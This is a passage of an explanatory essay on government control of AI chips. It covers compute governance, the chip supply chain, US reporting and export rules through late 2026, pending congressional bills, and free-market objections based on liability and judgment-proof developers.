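# Government control of AI chips: free-market objections and the case for early action

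## Background: AI chips and the two sides of the dispute

Government control of AI chips means any legal duty or limit that a state places on making, selling, holding or using the processors behind advanced artificial intelligence. Controls range from reporting requirements to bans on sales to entire countries. Governments are interested in these chips because the most capable AI systems need tens of thousands of them and only a few companies can make them. Free-market critics object that chip controls overreach, slow the economy and concentrate power. Supporters think the most capable systems are dangerous enough that governments should act before harm occurs.

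### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing power that trains or runs an AI system. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. An AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor that performs many of these operations at once. Most AI chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the case for governing AI through its hardware.

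A developer trains an AI model by starting with a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training software feeds the model text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its output. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. One answer takes little compute, but OpenAI serves around a billion users, so its total inference compute is large. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research, counting training as research. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability of its time.

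A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold American rules have used, would take about 94 million chip-hours, or 39 days on 100,000 H100s. This assumes the chips run at 30% of peak speed, the figure Sastry and colleagues use because chips in a large cluster never work at full speed. They put the cost at $100 million or more, but that minimum is very low. At the hourly rent given in their footnote, $5.60 a chip, the run would cost about $520 million. $100 million would buy 2×10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate they use for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

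The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, which used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Newer runs are probably bigger. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at one site in Texas, its largest run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reported that these were Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips. Calculating the run's FLOP total from the chip count would also require knowing how long it lasted. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

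Runs of this size happen in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Epoch AI estimates that it holds the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s and has 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. By comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's figures are outside estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that about four in five of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

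### The supply chain

Chipmakers use light to print circuits on silicon discs, and the finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print with it. The Decoder reported that ASML aims to build at least 60 of the standard type in 2026, 36% more than in 2025.

The next bottleneck is manufacturing. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures other firms' designs, has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. The processor also needs very fast memory, which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package.

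Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the main bottleneck in AI chip production moved from advanced packaging, in late 2024 and early 2025, to high-speed memory, which Epoch expects to remain in shortage through 2027. Four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all of the world's supply of this memory in the second half of 2025. But they used only about 11% of the most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, because the same factories also make chips for phones, PCs and networking equipment. A limit on high-speed memory or advanced packaging would fall almost entirely on AI, while a limit on advanced factories would also affect people outside the AI industry.

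Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, with over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs according to Sastry and colleagues, though Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Most AI chips go to cloud companies, which own data centres and rent out computing time. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

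AI developers are at the end of the chain, and some of the best known own hardly any hardware. Epoch AI's notes on chip ownership explain that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud firm CoreWeave, while Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, rents mainly from Amazon and Google. A government could therefore learn about their training runs from these cloud providers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A duty on every holder of AI chips would therefore also reach a great many businesses that build nothing near the frontier.

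### The argument from hardware

Sastry and his 18 co-authors, who worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere, describe an AI system as the product of data, algorithms and compute, plus the people who combine them. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them easily once somebody publishes them. They note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and his co-authors identify four properties that make them feasible to control.

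Compute is *detectable* because a large training run needs thousands of chips in one place, with enough power and cooling to run them. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's map of 99 data centres is decent evidence of this, since a small non-profit made it without any power to compel disclosure. But Epoch AI has trouble finding sites below about 100 megawatts, and Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. A regulator also needs the owner's records to learn what the chips are computing, because a photograph of the roof doesn't show that.

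AI chips are *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot occupy it at the same time. They are also *quantifiable*. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections, but nobody can measure a research team's talent that way. Finally, chips have a *concentrated supply chain*. A rule that binds ASML, TSMC and Nvidia affects nearly everybody who wants advanced chips, and a newcomer would need many years and billions of dollars to replace any of these companies.

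Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate the use of finished models too, but they think this is insufficient against the gravest risks. Training is too big to hide, but a single copy of a finished model runs on modest hardware. If the developer publishes the weights or thieves steal them, no regulator can find every copy.

The authors argue from these premises that a government could use compute in three ways: to see who is developing what, to steer resources toward some projects and away from others, and to enforce rules. Their examples range from reports on large training runs to a start switch that works only when several parties agree. They do not recommend all of these measures, and they disagree with one another about which are desirable.

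Some researchers who favour governing compute also acknowledge its dangers. Closer monitoring of computing can expose personal data. A regulator that collects details of training runs and data centres can leak commercial and strategic secrets to competitors or rival states. Growth may suffer, because much of the value of digital technology has come from people who did not have to ask permission. Central authority over compute could also tempt officials to abuse it and companies to capture the regulator. Three of these researchers, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), repeat the warning in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, where they call the approach a double-edged sword and write that "some things are better ungoverned."

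Their main answer is to confine controls to industrial-scale computing. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a narrow rule would leave ordinary computing alone. This answer is good when a rule first takes effect but weaker over time. They admit, when discussing identity checks on cloud customers, that a threshold that looks high now may later cover a sizable part of the industry. In the 28 months between GPT-4 and Grok 4, frontier training compute grew by a factor of 25, from 2×10²⁵ to 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

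### Security and safety

Chip controls serve two aims that people often conflate in public debate. The security aim is to keep advanced chips from rival states, in practice mostly China, so that their armed forces and companies do not catch up. The safety aim is to make AI development less dangerous wherever it happens, by letting a government know about the largest training runs and, in stronger versions, set conditions on them. Security controls affect foreign buyers, while safety controls mainly affect domestic developers.

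They also call for different evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, published a typical argument for the security aim: exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives some idea of the gap, putting Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about an eighteenth of Colossus 2. Such figures are relevant to whether export controls hold China back, but they are not a reason to make a developer in Texas report its training runs. Similarly, evidence that a frontier model can break into computer networks does not by itself show that China should be denied chips.

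A register of chip owners can still serve both purposes, since it helps export officials look for smuggled chips and safety regulators find large clusters. An essay in Asterisk goes further and proposes using export controls to support safety rules. Its author wants developers to register large training runs in advance and would reluctantly use export controls to keep chips in countries that enforce such a system.

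In other respects the aims conflict. Someone who wants America to outpace China may see every domestic reporting requirement as a handicap. Someone who fears the technology itself may worry that export controls will push China to build its own supply chain, which would weaken the power to govern AI through chips. Sastry and colleagues list this among the risks. China does seem to be building one, but slowly. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-speed memory will fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, although its lead in computing power per unit of memory will grow over the same period. A person can therefore consistently accept export controls and reject domestic oversight, or the reverse.

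### Who holds which position

Free-market opponents of chip controls start from permissionless innovation, the principle that new technology should be legal by default and that society should deal with harms as they appear. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, is the best-known writer in this camp, and Sastry and colleagues cite him on the economic cost of controls and the concentration of power. The camp also has financial backing. Fortune (2025) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had put millions of dollars into Leading the Future, a $100 million political action committee that lobbies against AI regulation. The committee opposes regulation in general, so a donation to it doesn't show what the donor thinks of any particular chip control.

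Some free-market writers would tolerate a narrow rule on hardware. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, in the newsletter From the New World, is a hostile review of the Sastry paper, but its author agrees that hardware is what a state can restrict with the least damage to individual rights. He argues that a limit on total FLOP would apply to every company alike, whereas a licensing office would favour established firms over start-ups. He calls a neutral cap on compute the best compromise in theory, but he distrusts registers of chips and doubts that real legislatures would ever pass such a cap.

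Chip firms have a financial reason to oppose export controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has publicly criticised American limits on exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped $1.4 billion of high-speed memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls almost entirely closed that market. Requiring American developers to report training runs would cost chip firms far less, so a firm's objection to export controls is a poor guide to its view of safety rules.

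Supporters of early action want governments to build the means of oversight before a disaster prompts them to. They include the Anthropic employee who wrote the Asterisk essay in a personal capacity and, with reservations, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield. They are mainly concerned with safety. Defenders of export controls also want the state to act early, but many of them want this only for security and would leave American developers alone.

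## Identify what the control requires

A chip control can be a form that a developer fills in every quarter or a switch that lets an official shut down a data centre. A strong objection to the switch may be a weak one to the form. Anyone judging a proposal should therefore establish who must do what, who learns what as a result, and whether a later government could undo the control. The table ranks the main types of control from least to most intrusive.

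| Control | Who must do what | Who learns what | Can a later government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on training runs | Developers report runs above a compute threshold | The government learns about the run, its security and its test results | Yes, but officials keep the information they already have |
| Know-your-customer checks | Chip sellers and cloud providers establish who their customers are | The seller learns who the customer is, and the government can ask | Yes, on the same terms |
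| Export licences | Exporters get permission before shipping | The government learns the buyer, product and quantity | Yes, but chips already abroad stay there |
| Location verification | Chipmakers or owners show where each chip is | The government, and often the chipmaker, learns the location | Partly: owners can delete software but cannot remove a hardware feature |
| Registration and inspection | Data-centre owners register sites and admit inspectors | Inspectors can learn what hardware a site has and, if they see its records, how customers use it | Yes, but not the leak of a secret |
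| Caps on compute | Developers, buyers or whole countries stay below a limit | The government must measure everyone near the limit | Yes, but nobody recovers the lost time |
| Remote halting | Chipmakers build in a stop mechanism and someone holds the key | The keyholder may learn which chips are running | Only with difficulty once the chips are in use |

The ranking is rough, because the burden depends on who bears it. A Malaysian cloud company that cannot get an export licence may lose more than an American one that has to admit an inspector. Real rules also combine several types. The latest, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, requires licences, customer checks and monthly reports.

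### Reports on large training runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required the Commerce Department to make developers report on "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly applicable models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

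Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. A separate duty applied to anyone, developer or not, who acquired or held a computing cluster with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster, about 100,000 H100s, could reach the 10²⁶ threshold for models in 39 days.

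The owner of a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A developer had to report its current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how it protected them from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The order listed subjects for these tests, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the possibility that a model could copy itself.

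BIS first collected this information through a compulsory survey in January 2024. It then proposed a permanent system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). A company above the thresholds would notify BIS every quarter of its activities in that quarter and its plans for the next six months. BIS would send back detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that fell below the thresholds would keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them. BIS would keep the answers confidential.

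The system required companies to notify BIS, but they did not need its approval to begin a run. BIS's stated reasons went beyond safety, as it also wanted to know whether the government should stimulate the development of particular models for the defence industry. The Federal Register notice therefore gives some support to critics who suspect that a reporting duty will turn into industrial policy. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, also objected on legal grounds, arguing that the order stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its purpose.

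President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the order as defunct. Trump ended the reporting duty with one signature, which is good evidence that a reporting rule made by executive order is easy to undo and that its supporters can't count on it to last.

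### Compute thresholds in European and state law

Other jurisdictions still use training compute to decide which developers have reporting duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception. Unless that argument succeeds, it must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

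California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. They must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, combines the 10²⁶ threshold with a $500 million revenue test and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

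The choice of threshold matters in practice. GPT-4, for example, is above the European threshold but well below the American ones. None of these three laws limits who may buy or hold a chip, so all three belong at the mild end of the scale. Illinois's SB 315 also uses a compute threshold. Its figure and duties are best taken from the final text, because a bill can change considerably after it first passes, as New York's RAISE Act did.

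### Know-your-customer checks

A know-your-customer check is done by whoever sells the chips or the computing time. Executive Order 14110 instructed the Commerce Department to propose such checks for American cloud companies. A cloud company would have had to report any foreign customer that used its service to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Its foreign resellers would have had to verify each foreign account holder's identity and record their address, means of payment and IP addresses. This part of the order did not cover American customers, and the instruction ended when the order was revoked.

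How much a check reveals depends on what the seller has to ask. Most large suppliers already know a customer's name and owner. A description of what the customer is training is much more sensitive, particularly when the cloud provider builds competing models, as Google and Amazon do. A proposal should therefore specify what the seller must find out, what it must pass to the government, and what it must not use for its own business.

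### The AI Diffusion Rule

Requiring an export licence lets the government approve or refuse an export before the chip leaves the country. The broadest American licensing scheme so far was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, officially the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with large exceptions.

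Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explained that buyers in 18 allied countries could receive unlimited quantities of AI chips, unless their parent company came from an arms-embargoed country. Officials would, by default, refuse applications for Macau and 23 arms-embargoed countries, including China. Every other country had a default allowance of 790 million TPP (total processing performance).

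BIS compares chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 15,800. The default allowance was therefore equivalent to roughly 50,000 high-end chips per country, the figure given in the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A country could double its allowance by giving security assurances to Washington. Colossus 2 alone now has the equivalent of 30 default allowances.

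Small orders didn't need a licence, up to a limit of 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, per customer each year. Large cloud companies could get one authorisation for data centres around the world, with conditions on where they put their chips. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), American and some allied companies with this authorisation had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

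The rule also controlled the export of some finished models. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a licence requirement for a model's weights if they were unpublished and training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. A developer could need a licence to send its own model to a data centre abroad, even if it shipped no hardware.

In May 2025, when most companies would have had to begin complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. Because BIS never enforced it, neither critics nor supporters have a record of how the country allowances would have affected sales or smuggling.

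### The January 2026 rule and American buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, requires customer checks and independent chip testing only for licensed exports to China and Macau. It places no duties on American buyers, though supporters of domestic oversight cite it as proof that such checks and tests are already normal.

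The rule relaxed an earlier control, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licences for advanced chips bound for China. BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a BIS statement that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology. Those conditions include the customer checks and tests, and BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence if the exporter cannot certify them.

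Under the customer checks, the Chinese recipient must screen out military users and other prohibited parties, and the exporter must describe the screening procedures to BIS. If the recipient rents out computing time, the exporter must list any intended remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The exporter must also verify that the recipient will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees.

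The testing takes place in the United States but applies only to chips being exported. Before export, a US-headquartered laboratory with no financial interest in the sale tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips' speed, memory and connections do not exceed what the exporter described in its application. The laboratory does not investigate what anyone will train on the chips.

The rule uses sales to American customers mainly as a benchmark for exports. An exporter must tell BIS how many units of the product it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States. The total performance it sends to China and Macau may not exceed half the total performance it has shipped to American customers. The exporter must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. The rule does not require American customers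 to identify themselves, submit to a test or file anything.

BIS issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act, which covers exports, re-exports and "in-country" transfers (those within a foreign country). The rule therefore doesn't cover an ordinary sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Ohio.

A supporter can still cite the rule for a more modest claim, that BIS considers customer screening and independent testing practical enough to require for a sale. There is little commercial evidence that they are practical. In December 2026 the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

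### The November 2026 rule

BIS's next major rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, tightened the controls again when it took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts both shipments to particular countries and what data centres anywhere abroad may do with American chips. BIS is accepting comments for 60 days, but companies must comply in the meantime.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS believes that these countries present a higher risk of diversion to China. An earlier draft, described in Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* (July 2025), covered only Malaysia and Thailand. The final rule also has a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among certain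 preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent do not need a licence in the five countries if the supplier reports to BIS every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the reports contain: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. A Singaporean telephone company or research institute that wants its own chips has to wait for a licence, while an American cloud company in Singapore does not. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* quotes an adviser to AI companies who expects less disruption for firms that rent from an American provider.

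The worldwide part of the rule covers rented computing. Companies headquartered in China had been unable to buy the best chips but could still use them in other countries' data centres. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The limit applies to the computing power that such a company can use, whatever the data centre's size. Linked sites count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among several buildings.

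Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch figures repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 30% of peak speed, those chips would take about 14 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters more than 100 times as large. The thresholds differ because a security rule is meant to deny a rival any substantial amount of compute, whereas a safety rule only needs to identify the few clusters that can train a frontier model. A domestic reporting rule that used the November trigger would affect a great many ordinary businesses.

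The rule also applies after the sale. A foreign data centre that bought its chips lawfully may need permission when it takes on a Chinese customer. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS treats such a change of use as a new transfer, and the worldwide rule has no exemption for foreign data centres run by American operators. Operators that were already supplying restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

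Suppliers must find out who will use the chips. If a data centre cannot or will not give enough information about its customers, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may need to know about their customers' customers, because a permitted company might rent the chips and then train a model for a Chinese firm. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule may affect those who finance overseas data centres as well as those who run them.

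BIS made an exception for data centres that provide computing power only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users of online shops and social media. The exception applies only if the system generates no new content and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent chips abroad to sort its catalogue, but its supplier may need a licence if the retailer uses the same number of chips to run a chatbot.

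Relaxing an export control can be harder to reverse than tightening one. BIS could withdraw the November licence requirements in a day, but it cannot retrieve an H200 that it allowed into China under the January rule. Tightening can also have lasting effects, because a buyer that loses access may turn permanently to another supplier.

### Tracking, inspection, caps and remote halting

Location verification requires the owner or manufacturer of a chip to show where it is. The evidence can be an inventory record, an on-site inspection or a signal from the chip. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of location verification for advanced chips that leave the United States. Officials can use a location check to learn that a chip has moved, but not what it is computing. Who learns the location depends on the design. If software sends it to Nvidia, Nvidia learns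 it as well as the government. A proposal should state how often a chip reports its location, how precisely, and to whom.

Registration and inspection would give officials more complete information. The duty to report large clusters under Executive Order 14110 came close to a national register, but the order did not set up routine inspections. The Defense Production Act, on which BIS relied, already lets the president require records and inspect premises when necessary to enforce or administer the Act. Whether that power covers routine AI inspections is a legal question. Other governments are also collecting data on hardware. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

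A cap can limit the size of a single training run, the number of chips one company holds, or the computing power of a whole country. The Diffusion Rule's country allowances were caps of the last type, and the January rule's 50% limit on sales to China is another. Both apply to exports, and none of the federal rules described here limits how much compute an American company may use at home, the kind of cap that worries free-market critics most. A government could repeal a domestic cap, but developers that had kept buying chips while it was in force could then train a much larger model almost at once.

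Remote halting is the most intrusive control on the scale because it lets someone other than the owner stop a chip. In one design, each chip would have a temporary permit and stop when it expired. Another would let whoever holds a key send a stop command. None of the American rules described here requires either. Repealing a law that required remote halting would not remove the mechanism from chips already in data centres, and anyone who obtained the key might be able to use it. A bill that requires location tracking should therefore state whether the same mechanism could also disable the chip.

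### The bills before Congress

The AI Overwatch Act would write part of export policy into law. Its sponsors are Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. Eastland reports that it would bar American companies from selling Blackwell-class chips, which are one generation more advanced than the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, this could make it harder for a later administration to relax them.

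The bill also covers rented chips. The White House added provisions on Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The November rule already restricts this access, but if Congress passes the bill, a later administration could not drop the provisions simply by rescinding the rule.

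The Match Act is about the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies over sales to China. If the talks did not produce matching restrictions, the administration would apply American controls to companies abroad. This would mainly affect ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron. An earlier version would have banned them from servicing some machines that Chinese factories already have. The latest version would let them continue with an American licence. The bill would place no new duty on buyers of finished chips, though it could reduce the number of chips that China makes.

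The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority to regulate access to advanced chips through overseas cloud services. The bill leaves the detailed duties to later rules, so its effect on a cloud company would depend on how the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used that authority. BIS had supported the bill, but in November it restricted remote access without waiting for Congress to pass it. The law firm WilmerHale therefore doubts whether BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule.

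Congressional leaders have agreed to put the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval they needed. The Remote Access Security Act was not one of the three. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so inclusion greatly improves a measure's chances. But Nvidia and the White House got a related proposal, the Gain AI Act, removed from the previous year's bill. It would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before exporters could send them to China.

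Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Marketplace published his estimate in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* on the day of Scott's approval. The final text of the defence bill had not appeared when Eastland wrote. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it, so the January and November rules continued to govern chip exports.

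## Ask whether markets, courts and insurers would manage the risk

A chip control is justified only if it reduces a danger that would otherwise go unmanaged. AI developers already face pressure from customers, contracts and courts, and free-market critics think this is enough. The critics have a good case for everyday harms, but a much weaker one for a catastrophe whose damage would cost more than the developer is worth.

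### The free-market default

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, contrasts permissionless innovation with the precautionary principle. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he describes the precautionary principle as a "mother, may I" approach to policy. He would let experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted laws against specific abuses, according to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Thierer, Castillo and Russell put the burden of proof on those who want a restriction, asking them for a "compelling case".

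Thierer's main evidence is the internet. In *Adam Thierer Testimony*, which he gave to a House subcommittee in May 2025, he credits 1990s lawmakers with leaving digital technology largely free of advance regulation. By 2022 the American digital economy had over $4 trillion of gross output and 8.9 million jobs. The industry grew large under light rules, but these figures don't show how much of the growth those rules caused, and they are little help in predicting how the same approach would handle a rare disaster.

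Under this approach, companies are still liable for the harm they cause. Thierer lists laws that already apply to AI, including bans on unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights law, laws on product recalls and defects, and the common law, under which courts have long made careless people compensate those they injure. Business customers can also write safety terms into their contracts, and a developer known for faulty products will lose sales. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, supports relying on existing law. It challenges the belief that fast-changing technology needs equally fast lawmaking and finds the same reflexive calls for new statutes at every stage from the printing press to generative AI.

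John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, doubts that regulators know enough to do better. In a 2024 essay, whose conclusion appears in Reason's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he accepts that AI will have complex and unforeseen effects on society, but argues that officials cannot manage effects they cannot foresee. *Fabulous essay on the history of trying to regulate technology* (2024) quotes his example of Gutenberg's movable type, which arguably led to the Protestant Reformation and a century of disastrous warfare. Nobody at the time foresaw this, and the Church responded with censorship. Cochrane would rely on competition, the rule of law and institutions that deal with problems as they occur. *Cochrane’s Law*, an admiring commentary, summarizes his conclusion that governments should not regulate AI until people have experience of what it does and what harm it causes.

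In a 2026 Cato Institute podcast, Cochrane said that economists normally expect supporters of a proposed regulation to document a market failure, show that the rule could fix it, and consider how the regulator might fail. He was especially worried about regulators who approve models before release. He expects them to start by asking a chatbot who won the 2020 election and to end up censoring it.

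These objections apply more to some controls than to others. Cochrane's point about foresight is strongest against rules that depend on a forecast, such as a cap on compute set at the level where officials expect danger to begin. A duty to report training runs needs no such forecast, and it would give officials some of the experience that Cochrane wants them to wait for. His warning about censorship is a good reason not to let officials decide what a model may say, but a register of chips would not give them that power.

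Free-market advocates rely heavily on competition to discipline AI companies. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Congress that every layer of the AI industry is competitive. *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (Chilson, 2025) counts 11 developers that had reached GPT-4's level by 2024 and notes that the largest cloud provider has only about 30% of its market. A customer who distrusts one developer can therefore switch to another.

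Competition works well for faults that customers notice. According to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a developer that stopped its models from inventing facts would gain a large competitive advantage, so developers have good commercial reasons to spend money on the problem. Trout expects competition to do much less to prevent catastrophes. Because catastrophes are rare and uncertain, a company that spends heavily on preventing them gets no reliable advantage and may fall behind its competitors. Many of the victims would also be people who never bought the product, so they couldn't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

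Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and recommends compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in the answer, although he says the company didn't fund the research. Some of his evidence is weak. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority, but this is only their opinion, and researchers may favour more research of most kinds. His account of the incentives doesn't depend on the survey.

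### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A factory that spreads lead dust over its neighbours has lower costs than one that filters its smoke, so it will go on polluting unless somebody makes it pay for the harm. Liability law is meant to correct this. If the factory must compensate its neighbours in full, it will install any filter that costs less than the harm it prevents.

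Liability fails to correct a company's incentives when the harm is larger than the company's assets. A company that would lose everything at $100 billion of damages would lose no more at $2 trillion, and its shareholders do not have to pay the difference. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The economist Steven Shavell explained that a party that cannot pay in full will disregard any potential liability beyond its assets.

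Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. A precaution would halve that chance. Its value is the half-percentage-point reduction multiplied by the loss, so it depends on whose loss we count.

| Whose loss | Loss if the catastrophe happens | Value of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $2 trillion | $10 billion |
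| The developer, uninsured | $100 billion | $500 million |
| The developer and its insurers, with $20 billion of cover | $120 billion | $600 million |
| A developer worth $800 billion, uninsured | $800 billion | $4 billion |

If the precaution costs $2 billion, society gains $8 billion from it on average, but the $100 billion developer loses $1.5 billion by paying for it. A developer that cares only about money will release the model without the precaution. The example also assumes that victims always win in court. If the developer instead expects to escape liability half the time, perhaps because the immediate cause was a criminal who misused the model, the precaution is worth only $250 million to it.

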